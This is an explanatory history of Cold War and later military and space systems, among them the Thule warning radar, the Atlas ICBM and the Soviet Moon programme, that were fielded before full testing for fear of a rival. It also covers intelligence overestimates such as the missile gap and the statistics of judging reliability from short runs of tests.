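# Military and space systems fielded early for fear of a rival

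## How a system normally enters service, and what counts as fielding it early

Governments have often put weapons, warning systems and rockets into service before finishing the tests, because they feared that a rival would have them first. On 1 October 1960 the United States Air Force declared its first missile-warning radar site, at Thule in Greenland, usable. Four days later the rising moon set off the highest alarm the system could give. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS, 1957-1964*, an official Air Force history of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, the engineers still had to finish calibrating the equipment and run a battery of checks on it.

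Most of the documented cases come from the Cold War. They include radars, satellites, missile defences, ballistic missiles and their warheads, launch vehicles and crewed spacecraft. It is hard to tell how much haste contributed to any failures, because new and complicated machines also fail in programmes that nobody hurried. Judging this requires knowing how a system normally enters service and which steps a hurried programme leaves out.

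### From requirement to service

Fielding a system means giving it to the people who will use it in actual operations. In the textbook process, the future user first writes a requirement, which states what the system must do. This should prevent the expense of building the wrong thing, and it also determines what testers will later check. According to Ray's summary, the Air Force's November 1957 requirement for the warning radars called for 100 per cent reliability in all weathers and the rejection of false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, though the summary does not mention the moon.

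Engineers then turn the requirement into a design, and reviewers look for technology that isn't ready and parts that won't work together. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006), a review of American missile defence by Congress's auditors, describes a planned sequence of eight events. The builders were to assess every critical technology, finish the design and demonstrate it in tests, all before anyone decided to produce and field the system.

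Builders test components to find weak parts while they are still cheap to replace. They shake a circuit board, for example, or run a rocket engine with the stage bolted to the ground (a static firing). GAO traces the failure of one interceptor flight in December 2002 to a circuit pin that broke from fatigue caused by flight vibration. The contractor had not tested thoroughly enough to find the problem.

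Full-system tests look for faults that appear only when parts that work separately are combined. For instance, the radar on a US Navy Aegis warship had tracked a real target in one test, and in another the ship had passed tracking data to the computers that aim the land-based interceptors. The Aegis programme office thought this was enough. The Pentagon's test officials told GAO that the ship needed to do both together in real time to show how much error the combination introduced.

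All of these are normally developmental tests, which the builders run to find out whether the design works. An operational test finds out whether the system works in use. *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces, defines it as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine a weapon's effectiveness and suitability for typical military users. Benson (1991), in *An Introduction to Operational Testing and AFOTEC*, a handbook from the Air Force's test centre, summarises these two qualities as "is it capable?" and "will it be available?" A radar that detects every missile but breaks down every other night is capable but not available. The Air Force has typical operators and mechanics do the testing because test pilots and contractors' technicians know the equipment too well to judge it reliably.

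Acceptance is the user's formal decision, based on set conditions, that a system may enter service. It is the last good opportunity to refuse equipment that falls short of the requirement. The decision is more reliable when the testers do not report to the managers responsible for the schedule. Under the U.S. Code, for example, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is independent of every official responsible for acquisition and can take an opinion straight to the Secretary of Defense without anyone else's approval.

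A system reaches initial operational capability (IOC) on the date its user declares it usable in some limited form. *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide from the Pentagon's Defense Acquisition University, sets the threshold at the point where some of the intended units have the system and can use and maintain it. Full operational capability comes when all of those units meet the same standard. Between the two, a small number of users can find the remaining problems before everyone depends on the system.

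Thule took these steps in a different order. Its IOC date was 1 October 1960, but the Air Force did not declare the site manually operable until 31 December, or automatically operable until 30 January 1961. RCA, the contractor, employed about 700 people to run and maintain it, and Air Defense Command did not formally take possession until 5 January 1962, fifteen months after the IOC date. The IOC date would be hard to defend under DAU's definition, so it is safer to judge a system by what it could do at the time than by its declared status.

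### How a programme gets ahead of its tests

A programme can save time by dropping a step, postponing it until after fielding, or using concurrency, which means developing, testing, producing and deploying a system at the same time instead of in sequence. In *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, Glass (1988) measured concurrency as the share of initial operational testing that a programme planned to complete after the go-ahead for production. The F/A-18 aircraft scored zero, because all its testing was due before production began, and the Patriot missile scored 83 per cent.

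The U.S. Code limits how many units a major weapons programme may build before it is tested, but this rule does not stop the Pentagon from using a system early. A programme may not go beyond a low initial rate of production until initial operational testing is complete and Congress has received a report from the Pentagon's director of operational testing. Computer modelling and simulation alone do not count as an operational test. If the Pentagon decides to use a system sooner, the director must report as soon as practicable after that decision.

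Even when they had time, the armed services did not reliably follow the textbook order. Under the Air Force's 1956 rules, according to AFOTEC's *Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation, 1941-1973*, testing had eight phases, and the independent testers entered at the seventh, when units often already had the equipment. The Air Force then cut the eight phases to three to shorten the process, but kept operational testing at the end. Benson reports that the findings usually came far too late to affect the design and often led to costly changes to equipment after delivery. Of 22 weapon systems that the United States sent to Southeast Asia between 1965 and 1970, only three had gone through operational testing before the production decision, and 21 showed deficiencies in combat. Most of the 22 had not been designed for a jungle war against guerrillas, so the figure does not isolate the effect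 of late testing.

Policy has since swung back and forth. AIAA, the American society of aerospace engineers, says speed is becoming the main organising principle of weapons buying under the reforms in the fiscal 2026 defence act. "Early" therefore has to mean early against a programme's own plan or the rules of its day, because a great many ordinary programmes were early by the standard of the ideal sequence.

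### Which cases count

This history includes cases in which the records show that fear of a rival set or changed the delivery date. The records must also identify a test or component that the programme postponed, and include the results, good or bad, after the system entered service.

The radar site at Thule counts as fielded early for fear of a rival, with one qualification. The Air Force had shelved a plan for such radars in 1955 because three sites would have cost about $1.3 billion. It revived the plan within weeks of the launch of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite, in October 1957, when intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union would be able to launch 100 intercontinental missiles by 1960. The site opened without its tracking radars, which were meant partly to reduce false alarms, and Ray records the false alarms that followed. The qualification is that a Pentagon spending ceiling,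 not fear of the Soviet Union, made the trackers late, though fear probably explains why the Air Force went on watch without them.

This report uses wartime emergencies only for comparison. Glass counts the depth charges of the First World War and the atomic bomb among the weapons that governments put into production while still developing them under wartime pressure. In a war the enemy is already attacking, and combat quickly shows whether the equipment works. A half-tested system fielded in peacetime can stand on alert for years without anyone learning what it would have done, because the attack may never come. Unhurried programmes are also useful for comparison because they give some idea of how often new equipment fails even without a rush.

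### What can be counted

The measurable outcomes are failed launches, false alarms, deaths, retrofit costs, months of delay and the share of equipment that is unusable. None of these figures means much alone. Five failed launches would be a decent record in a hundred attempts but a disaster in six, and a count of false alarms is hard to interpret without the number of months on watch.

Delay usually means slippage in the date of initial operational capability (IOC). Glass gives a slippage of 41 months for the Copperhead guided artillery shell. This measure understates the delay when a programme declares IOC before the equipment is ready, so the date on which the system actually worked is better where the records allow it.

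The share of unusable equipment is even harder to measure. By the end of 2005 the United States had fielded ten interceptors in its ground-based missile defence, and programme officials had recommended removing the first nine from their silos to replace questionable parts. Nobody knows how many of the nine would have failed, since questionable parts may still work. The interceptors were also due for upgrades, so it is difficult to say how much of the cost resulted from haste.

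### How little a short run of successes proves

Reliability is the share of attempts in which a system does what its users require. If the true reliability is R and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is R^n. The 95% lower bound is the value of R at which that chance is 5%. Setting R^n = 0.05 gives R = 0.05^(1/n).

| Successes, with no failures | 95% lower bound on reliability |
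|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Five successful flights in a row cannot rule out a rocket that fails almost half the time. *Reliability-Confidence Combinations for Small-Sample Tests of Aerospace Ordnance Items* (Benedict, 1968), a Jet Propulsion Laboratory report, gives the general formula for tests without a failure, R^n = 1 − confidence, where R is the reliability and n is the number of tests. It traces the method to telephone engineers of the 1920s. The same five successes show a reliability of at least 90% with 41% confidence, 80% with 67%, or 50% with 97%, so an official who quotes the reliability without the confidence tells the public very little. Benedict also calculated that showing 99.9% reliability at only 70% confidence would take about 1,200 samples for each type of destructive test, which he thought too expensive in many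 cases.

The best guess is higher than the lower bound. If every reliability between 0 and 100% was equally likely beforehand, the average after n straight successes is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 86% for five successes. A system that is 99% reliable still has about a 5% chance of failing at least once in five attempts, so one early failure is only weak evidence of an unreliable design.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and alike. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined how doubting this affects an assessor's confidence in software, and found that the assumption can make assessments extremely optimistic. Failures can cluster, because a run of related inputs can trigger the same fault. At the extreme of their model, where a success always follows a success and a failure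 always follows a failure, n successes are exactly as likely as one. Five successful trials then provide no more evidence than one, and the bound falls from 55% to 5%.

Real test programmes presumably lie between the two, but early tests tend to resemble one another. GAO reports that in the early Aegis trials, the testers controlled the ship's position to improve the chance of an intercept, and the trials took place within limits on sea state, weather and time of day. A system could pass ten such trials without being tested in a storm. Builders also change the design between flights, so a run of successes may not all come from the same design.

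Even these numbers are often missing. Ray's history carried a marking that ruled out automatic declassification. In 2003 the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency set a numerical goal for the probability that its first fielded system would succeed in an engagement, but it kept the figure secret. An outsider can therefore compare the number of interceptors with the plan, but not their expected performance.

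Disasters also tend to leave more records than successes, because someone has to investigate them. Glass gives the Pershing I missile only a few lines, reporting that the Army's programme won approval for production more than two years before field testing began, and met its most critical deadlines and performance goals without significant cost increases or delays. A history that relies on accident inquiries will miss cases like that and make haste look more dangerous than it was. Secrecy can have the opposite effect, because false alarms and faulty warheads that stay classified are left out.

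## How fear of a rival sets the delivery date

When a government hurries a weapon for fear of a rival, it usually bases the delivery date on an estimate of what the rival will have and when. Political leaders accept the estimate and promise a response by a set date, and the programme's managers work backwards from there to decide how long each stage may take. Full-system and operational tests come near the end, so they lose the most time when earlier stages run late.

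The radar at Thule went through each of these steps. When the Air Force shelved its first plan in 1955, its planners expected the Soviet Union to have intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) perhaps by the early 1960s. After Sputnik, the forecast was 100 ICBMs by 1960. According to Ray, the Air Force planned to finish Thule in 1959, the Alaskan site in early 1960 and the British one in 1961. Congress voted money for Thule in January 1958, which left less than two years to put up four antennas, each 165 feet high and 400 feet wide, on permafrost. Builders installed some systems while engineers were still developing them.

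Fear explains the Air Force's change of mind better than the lower price does, especially as the reversal came less than five weeks after Sputnik. The estimate for the three sites had fallen from $1.3 billion to about $750 million, but in May 1958 the Pentagon allowed $822.7 million for just two of them and a display centre in Colorado, so it was willing to spend well beyond the new estimate.

### The missile gap

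The "missile gap" was a growing belief in the West that the Soviet Union was getting ICBMs earlier than the United States, and in greater numbers (Bird and Bird, in the CIA collection *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*). American analysts had at first expected the Soviet Union to have a few usable ICBMs in 1960 or 1961. After a successful Soviet test in August 1957, and then Sputnik, they moved that estimate up to between mid-1958 and mid-1959 (CIA, *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*). In December 1957, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* estimated that the first ten or so missiles could grow to 100 about a year later and to 500 within two or three years. The United States planned to have 24 Atlas missiles, its first ICBMs, by 1960 and 65 by 1961.

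These were estimates of what Soviet industry could do. The State Department's 1958 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, warns in a footnote that the figures of 100 and 500 were "selected arbitrarily" to give some measure of Soviet capacity and did not represent probable requirements or stockpiles. A planner who needs one number for a schedule can easily overlook this caveat.

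The analysts' one solid clue was the number of Soviet test flights, and by August 1958 they had counted only six ICBM firings. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, the company that built the Atlas, thought the CIA must have missed some. In Convair's experience a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready, so a country about to deploy 100 must have flown more than six. The CIA's analysts slowly concluded instead that the count was right and the deployment forecast was wrong. A year later a panel of outside experts found 25 tests where it had expected 30 to 40. It called the Soviet pace "deliberate", but still thought the Soviets might have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

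The estimates for mid-1961 then fell as the date approached. The table gives the number of Soviet ICBM launchers. Its first row comes from the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, the second from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the third from Bird and Bird, and the last from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

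| Date of estimate | CIA or majority view | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | about 140 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | "a few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | agreed with majority |

Later analysis of the whole Soviet programme put the true number at four in both mid-1960 and mid-1961. The February 1960 forecast for mid-1961, made less than eighteen months ahead, was therefore 35 to 50 times too high.

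The correction took so long because analysts had to show that missiles were absent, and a photograph with no missiles in it proved little while most of the Soviet Union remained unphotographed. The CIA's CORONA satellite first returned usable pictures in August 1960, on its fourteenth attempt, and that one flight covered more Soviet territory than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights. By the summer of 1961 the satellites had found two ICBM complexes, and many suspected sites had turned out to be empty or barely begun. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, had reported that spring that the missile gap was a hoax.

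Even in September, the analysts had good photographs of only a little more than half of the likeliest deployment areas, so they could not prove that there were exactly four launchers. The upper figure of 25 allowed for sites they might have missed. Their new forecast was much better. They expected 75 to 125 launchers in mid-1963, and the actual number was 91.

The original mistake was about Soviet intentions. The first ICBM to fly, a Soviet missile that the Americans called the SS-6, was reliable but cumbersome as a weapon. It needed a huge amount of support equipment, and its supercooled fuel could not stay in the missile for long. The analysts saw continued tests and assumed that wide deployment would follow. They later concluded that in about 1958 the Soviet leaders had decided to field only a few and continue developing a smaller successor. The Americans were hurrying to match a force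 that the Soviets weren't building.

### The Rumsfeld Commission

In January 1960 senators demanded to know why Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, had changed the "yardstick" from what a rival could do to what it would do. Confusion between the two came up again in the 1990s. In 1995 the American intelligence agencies forecast that no country beyond the declared nuclear powers would have a missile able to threaten the 48 contiguous states within 15 years. Congress then appointed a nine-member commission under Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, to re-examine the question.

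The Rumsfeld Commission's *Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* concluded in July 1998 that North Korea and Iran would be able to "inflict major destruction" on the United States within about five years of deciding to do so, and Iraq within ten. The commission's *Executive Summary* (1998) added that the United States might not know about the decision for several of those years. On 31 August, North Korea launched a three-stage rocket, which failed to put its small satellite into orbit. The host of an event recorded in the Heritage Foundation's *The Growing Ballistic Missile Threat* said that this launch, an Iranian missile test and the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests had confirmed the commission's conclusions.

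Five years after the commission's report, Thielmann (2003) found in *Rumsfeld Reprise?* that none of the newer missile countries had tested an ICBM, which the commission defined as a missile that flies more than 5,500 kilometres. None of their missiles had flown even 3,000. North Korea first tested a missile of intercontinental range in July 2017, nineteen years after the report, and Iran had not done so by then.

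The commissioners had never given a calendar date, however. Richard Garwin, a physicist who served on the commission, pointed out in an article on the Federation of American Scientists website that they had not said a threat would emerge within five years. They counted the five years from a decision that outsiders might not detect, so no period without a test could prove them wrong. Still, they also wrote that both countries placed a high priority on threatening American territory and were "even now" pursuing missiles to do it. Most readers would take that to mean the five years had already begun, and Thielmann reasonably criticises them for giving that impression. But North Korea had suspended its long-range flight tests for part of the period, so the lack of tests is only partial evidence that it could not have flown such a missile.

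The warning changed how the intelligence agencies wrote about missile threats. In its own 1998 assessment, the CIA had estimated how likely each route to an ICBM was, which the commission had not done. According to the Arms Control Association, the CIA judged the quickest routes "unlikely". In their 1999 estimate, the agencies began counting a missile as a threat from its first flight test rather than from its initial operational capability. This made the date of every threat years earlier without any change in the missiles. Thielmann also argues that the report and the North Korean launch together helped end the treaty that limited American missile defences. In 2002 the US government decided to field its first interceptors against long-range missiles.

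### The Soviet decision to race to the Moon

The Soviet leaders also based the date for their Moon landing on their rival's. In May 1961 President Kennedy publicly set the goal of landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. American analysts had thought as early as 1958 that the Soviet Union might manage a landing some time after 1965, but the Soviet government had approved no such project when Kennedy spoke, and it approved none for another three years. On 3 August 1964, with American Saturn rockets already flying, it secretly ordered a crewed flight around the Moon in 1967 and a landing in 1967 or 1968. These dates fell just ahead of Kennedy's deadline, and 1967 was also the fiftieth anniversary of the Russian Revolution.

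The order gave Sergei Korolev, the chief designer of Soviet spaceships, at most four and a half years to finish the giant N1 rocket, build a lander and fly them both. The N1 first flew in February 1969, after the period set for the landing had ended. The programme cost 4.5 billion roubles, according to *Fighting Each Other* (Siddiqi, 2014), and most Soviet citizens had never heard of it until the newspaper *Izvestiia* published an account in 1989.

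The American plan was real and public, so this case involved no inflated estimate. But the three years of inaction suggest that fear of the Americans was not enough by itself to make the Soviets act. Soviet rocket designers had wanted to go into space long before Kennedy's speech. Siddiqi describes how a successful nuclear missile test in 1956 raised their standing, until Korolev could telephone Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, directly. Designers who had that access and needed money for an expensive ambition had good reason to keep reminding him of the American programme.

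### Insurance or self-interest

Acting on a poor estimate can still be sensible, because a defence that arrives after the attack is useless. A Soviet missile would have taken 33 to 46 minutes to reach the United States. The warning radars were meant to give at least 15 minutes' notice, enough for bombers to take off. Since the radars took years to build, waiting for proof of a Soviet missile force could have left the country without warning for years after it appeared.

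Suppose p is the probability that the rival's weapon arrives before an unhurried defence would, L is the loss that a working defence would then prevent, and r is the probability that the hurried defence works. It is then worth spending up to p × r × L to hurry. If L is the loss of whole cities, even a small p justifies spending a lot. But skipping tests lowers r, so the insurance argument justifies an early start and a big budget much better than it justifies an untested system.

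The Air Force's 1955 forecast of Soviet ICBMs in the early 1960s was more accurate than the alarming forecast of 1957, since the Soviet Union had 38 launchers in mid-1962 and 91 a year later. If the Air Force had started building in 1955, it would probably have had time to test the radars thoroughly before the Soviet Union had many missiles. Instead it began its watch at Thule with unfinished equipment in October 1960, a few months after the Soviet Union had four launchers. Even that many missiles could have destroyed four cities, and nobody in Washington knew there were so few.

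Some of the best evidence that the fears were sincere comes from people who had little to gain from them. In August 1960 the Army's head of intelligence doubted that the Soviet Union had more than an emergency ability to fire a few ICBMs, probably from test sites. But in a footnote to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, he called it "prudent to assume", for planning purposes, that the first missiles had become operational by the start of that year. The CIA had no missile force of its own to pay for, yet its forecast for mid-1961 was still nearly forty times too high. Soviet leaders also tried hard to mislead everyone. Khrushchev announced in February 1959 that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June accepted this as fact.

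There is good evidence of self-interest too. The Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, generally gave the highest figures. The Army and Navy competed with it for money and gave the lowest. In early 1960 the Air Force briefed senior officials on a long list of suspected launch sites without showing the supporting evidence to the committee responsible for checking it. The committee later got the list, examined about 95 locations, and could confirm only the known test range.

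The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a 1983 chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, traces the ICBM forecast to an earlier scare about bombers. At a Moscow air show in 1955, American observers counted 28 of the new Bison bombers, and Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* concludes that the same ten aircraft had apparently flown past in different formations, though Kaplan says nobody has confirmed this. By 1956 the official forecast was 500 long-range bombers within four or five years. CIA economists then noticed that the numbers on the bombers' tails ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and so on, but never in 15 to 19. The factory was evidently building bombers in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. According to Kaplan, when the bomber forecast collapsed, Air Force analysts replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the figure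 of 500.

Contractors helped to spread the alarm. Lanphier took his claim about hidden tests to Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary with presidential ambitions, who took it to Dulles and then to President Eisenhower. An interagency committee searched for the extra tests, found none, and suspected that Lanphier's informants had counted shorter-range missiles as ICBMs. Lanphier's company, Convair, stood to win a large missile contract if the Soviet programme was big, and Neufeld (1990), in an official Air Force history, records that its engineers had been lobbying for long-range rockets since the late 1940s. But Neufeld also finds real alarm among officials. After intelligence reports of a Soviet lead in missiles and a Soviet hydrogen test in 1953, Trevor Gardner, the civilian who pushed the Atlas programme hardest, decided that the communist threat outweighed the need to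 save money.

Self-interest explains why the Air Force's estimates were higher than the Army's much better than it explains why everyone's were too high. Kaplan himself says that even the CIA's sceptics believed the Soviet Union wanted a large force aimed at the United States. The selective use of estimates did more harm among people who didn't know that the agencies disagreed. After 1958, analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, received estimates only from the Air Force. They believed they were being cautious when they tested their conclusions against 150 or 250 Soviet missiles, and they didn't know that other agencies were forecasting 50.

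Eisenhower saw all the estimates and was harder to frighten. In 1958 he sent an aide, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had happened to the bomber gap. Goodpaster reported that the forecast had relied on false production rates and on a second bomber factory that the Soviet Union never built. The report made Eisenhower feel safer resisting the new scare.

Politics also shaped the 1998 commission. The Republican majority in Congress chose six of its nine members, after a panel under Robert Gates, a former CIA director, had found "no breach of the integrity" of the 1995 estimate, according to PBS. Garwin thought many of the estimate's critics disliked it because it gave them no reason to deploy a national missile defence at once. Yet all nine commissioners, including Garwin, agreed about the threat but still disagreed about how to respond, so they were probably not all simply making the case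 for a weapon.

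## Building, testing and deploying at the same time

The Atlas missile had a delivery date before its design was final. In 1954 a committee of scientists under the mathematician John von Neumann estimated that the United States could have an operational ICBM six to eight years after design work began, or between 1960 and 1962. The Air Force gave the job to a new office, the Western Development Division under General Bernard Schriever, which aimed for 1960.

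Schriever's planners worked backwards from that date. According to Bair (2003), in *An Examination of Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Development Within the United States*, they expected to need 26 months to build a factory for the first prototypes, 33 months to develop a training programme and teach the crews, and 40 months to construct the bases. Doing these jobs one after another would have taken 99 months, until late 1962, not counting flight tests.

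The planners chose concurrency, which meant building, testing and deploying the systems at the same time. They kept every stage of a normal programme, including the tests, but managers had to order factories, bases and training before they had the test results they would normally wait for.

### Parallel designs, early bases

Some Air Force staff officers had wanted to go more slowly. According to the Warren Museum's *Atlas (SM-65)*, they proposed to develop the engines, fuselage, guidance and re-entry vehicle (which carries the warhead back through the atmosphere) before building a test missile. A compromise plan of 1953 would have put the Atlas into service in 1965.

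Schriever's office developed these parts at the same time. Where it was unsure which design would work, it hired two firms to try different ones. For example, North American and Aerojet both built engines, and General Electric and AVCO both built re-entry vehicles. In autumn 1955 the office also started a second ICBM, the Titan, partly in case the whole Atlas failed. Critics thought this wasteful, but the office argued that competition saved time and that no single contractor could halt the programme.

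Designing everything at once is difficult because each part has to fit others that don't exist yet. *The USAF Missile Program, A Triumph of Orderly Engineering* (Butz, 1964) gives the example of a turbopump, which feeds propellant to an engine. If it vibrated more than its specification allowed, engineers might have to change the engine, the missile's structure and even the warhead. Schriever's staff tracked the parts' progress on more than 400 charts. Butz, who was defending concurrency, considered the orderly handling of changes probably the programme's greatest achievement.

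Construction of the launch sites began before the first Atlas flight. Neufeld dates the start of work to May 1957, and the first Atlas flew on 11 June. It lost thrust after about 24 seconds and looped through its own trail of fire until a safety officer destroyed it, according to FAS's *The 6555th, Chapter III, Section 5*, an Air Force unit history by Mark Cleary. In August the Air Force chose a site in Wyoming for the first operational base. The second Atlas failed in September, and the first launch crews were due to begin training in October. No Atlas made a completely successful flight until 17 December.

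The crews then had to keep up with changes to the missile. The Atlas D, the first model to enter service, received steering corrections by radio from a ground station, while the later E and F models steered themselves. Some Ds stood upright beside a gantry and others lay in buildings above ground. The E lay in a concrete "coffin" and the F stood in a silo.

The Air Force also accepted weaknesses in the first bases to save construction time. The early launch buildings could withstand blast pressure of only 5 pounds per square inch, compared with 100 for the later silos. A radio station could guide only one missile every 15 minutes, and the launchers stood so close to it that one Soviet warhead could have destroyed them all. General Thomas White, who later became head of the Air Force, had already accepted that the first ICBMs would probably have "certain marginal technical features".

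The Air Force declared the Atlas operational in September 1959, almost four months before the von Neumann committee's earliest date and more than three years before its latest. Bair credits Schriever with beating the committee's date by two years, but a few months is the safer figure because Bair also gives that date as 1960.

The saving looks larger when compared with a programme that finished each stage before starting the next. If the Air Force had waited for the Atlas D's first successful flight, in July 1959, before starting on the bases, the forty months of construction would have ended in November 1962. The F-102 fighter took ten years from concept to completion, even though the Air Force already had jet fighters.

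### Three explosions and a declaration

The first three Atlas Ds flew on 14 April, 18 May and 6 June 1959, according to Spaceline's *Atlas D Fact Sheet*. All three exploded within three minutes of launch. Neil McElroy, the Defense Secretary, told reporters that five Atlases in a row had failed and that the missile would be at least 60 days late. The fourth D succeeded, so his count of five must have included older models. Time reported that he also said the country need not worry, because the Soviet Union was having serious trouble with its own ICBMs.

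The fourth Atlas D flew successfully on 28 July and the fifth on 11 August. The Air Force accepted the missile on 1 September, after two successes in five Atlas D launches from Cape Canaveral. Even counting only the two flights after the explosions, the 95% lower confidence bound on the missile's reliability was 22%.

On 9 September Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, launched its first Atlas from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. The missile came down within a mile of its target near Wake Island, 5,152 miles away, according to the San Diego Air and Space Museum's *Operational Readiness, Brief Deployment Then Stand-Down*. According to Spaceline, the Atlas became operational the same day. The force was three missiles on open pads at Vandenberg, and SAC put one on alert soon afterwards. The National Park Service's *The Atlas Missile* dates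 the deployment of all three to 31 October, seven weeks after Spaceline's date.

### Why the generals expected half the missiles to fail

On 16 May 1961, members of the House of Representatives asked Air Force generals whether their missiles worked. The record of the hearing, *Missile Procurement, Air Force* (1961), includes figures that were secret at the time. General Thomas Gerrity, who ran the missile programmes, reported on 231 test launches of the Atlas, the Titan, the shorter-range Thor and the Minuteman, a new solid-fuel ICBM.

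| Result | Launches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Complete success | 159 | 69% |
| Partial success | 34 | 15% |
| Failure | 38 | 16% |

Gerald Ford, the future president, pointed out that this was much better than the roughly 50% an earlier witness had forecast. General Mark Bradley replied that 50% was still about right for the missiles on their operational pads.

Another congressman, Phil Weaver, found this odd because he thought the Air Force should have learned from its tests and improved. Bradley explained that people who had worked with the missile throughout its development had carried out the test launches under careful conditions. In the field, SAC's crews had to make a production missile work with a new pad and new ground equipment. Gerrity said reliability drops in a similar way at every step of development: when engineers combine components into a subsystem, when they combine subsystems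 into a missile, when the missile first flies, and when ordinary crews take over. After each drop, the engineers look for the faults and raise reliability again. Gerrity attributed roughly a quarter of all failures to ground equipment and the rest to trouble in flight.

Gerrity also assured the committee that the Air Force studied every failure and avoided repeating it. The results for space launches don't show much improvement. Military rockets had made 61 such launches since August 1958, and eight had failed because of the rocket. One failure came in the first third of the period, three in the second and four in the last. Eight failures are too few to establish a trend, and the Air Force could have fixed each fault and still had later launches fail from different ones.

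The 50% figure was a guess based on experience. SAC did not have permission to launch missiles from its operational bases, so it tested them in California or Florida. Anderson (1960), an officer at SAC's headquarters, pointed out in *What Reliability Means to SAC* that these tests did not truly measure the reliability of a missile based in Wyoming. He also calculated that if five missiles out of ten succeeded under realistic conditions, the true reliability could be anywhere from 27% to 73%, with only 80% confidence.

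At the time of the hearing, SAC had 27 Atlases in service, 22 of them ready to fire. If half of those worked, about 11 would have reached their targets. The Soviet Union had only four ICBM launchers in mid-1961, so even an unreliable Atlas force was substantial by comparison. The generals asked for enough missiles to allow for failures.

But making up for poor reliability with more missiles is expensive. Anderson imagined that SAC wanted a 95% chance of destroying each of 200 targets, and assumed that one delivered warhead would destroy a target. With missiles that work 80% of the time, SAC would need two per target, or 400 in all. At 40% it would need 1,200. The same calculation gives 1,000 missiles at the generals' figure of 50%, or five per target, because four would fall just short of a 95% chance.

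### How the reliability of parts multiplies

The Air Force's goal for a complete missile system was 90%. Gerrity told the committee that going higher would cost too much. A missile works only if every essential part works, so if the parts fail independently, its reliability is the product of theirs:

R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

To reach 90% reliability, the Air Force required 99.4% from the airframe, 98.8% from the control system and 97.4% from the engines. (One transcription of the hearing has 87.4% for the engines, but that alone would have made the goal impossible.) Together, these three would achieve 95.7% (0.994 × 0.988 × 0.974), so the guidance, the nose cone and everything else had to achieve about 94% between them (0.90 ÷ 0.957).

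Smaller parts had to meet an even higher standard. The guidance system's power supply had to be 99.8% reliable, and its electrolytic capacitors 99.87%. A missile with about 80 essential parts as reliable as those capacitors would be 90% reliable, even if nothing else in it ever failed.

The next table assumes that all the parts are equally reliable and that the missile needs every one of them.

| Number of essential parts | Reliability of each part in a 50% missile | Reliability of each part in a 90% missile |
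|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.3% | 99.0% |
| 100 | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.93% | 99.99% |

A missile that depends on ten subsystems, each working 93% of the time, fails about half the time. The failure of one small part can also destroy a missile. In April 1964, a valve stuck on an Atlas F during a training launch, and one of its engines failed to start. The missile fell over and exploded on the ground, according to *Atlas Missile 3F*, a page on an enthusiasts' website.

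Anderson warned against using the simple product of the parts' reliabilities as a forecast. The product leaves out the harm that parts can do to one another, as with Butz's vibrating pump, and mistakes by the crew unless they are added as another factor. It is more useful for setting targets. It also explains why simplifying a missile can help more than improving its parts. The Titan II had half as many valves as the Titan I, and its programme director expected its first squadron to start at 70 to 75%, compared with a forecast of about 50% for the first Titan I squadron.

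The Atlas was unlikely ever to reach 90%. Its project officer, Colonel Zoeckler, told the committee that the contract for the last model, the F, set a goal of 85%, and that a higher figure would not be worth the cost. The Air Force specified 90.5% for the Minuteman but would accept missiles as poor as 59%, according to a Navy memo of March 1959 summarised in *Cold War/World War III (1945-1992)*, an online catalogue of declassified documents. The Navy was promoting its own missile, the Polaris, so it had a reason to look for weaknesses in the Minuteman.

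### Golden Ram

SAC's crews had depended heavily on Convair, which built the Atlas. Convair trained them at Vandenberg, and Neufeld records that the company did about 70% of the work of installing and checking the equipment. In September 1960 the Air Force assumed the crews were ready to take over. According to the San Diego museum, the first five launches under SAC's direction all failed. Investigators concluded that the Air Force, a year after declaring the Atlas operational, was nowhere near ready to operate it without supervision.

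The Air Force responded with an intensive training programme called Golden Ram, which ran from November 1960 to August 1961. It gave the missile units simpler documents and procedures. Schriever required five successful launches in a row before he would consider the programme a success, and SAC's crews had to carry out the last two without help from Convair.

A missile that works half the time has about a 3% chance of succeeding in five launches in a row (0.5⁵ = 1/32), and one that works 90% of the time has a 59% chance. The rule was therefore quite a good way to identify a bad missile, though a good one would often have gone back for more work.

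But these are the odds for five launches chosen in advance. The rule was weaker if the programme could keep launching until it got five successes in a row. Over twenty launches, a missile whose success rate never rose above 50% would have about a one in four chance of such a run. The crews' own part of the test was weaker still, because a missile with that success rate succeeds twice in a row one time in four.

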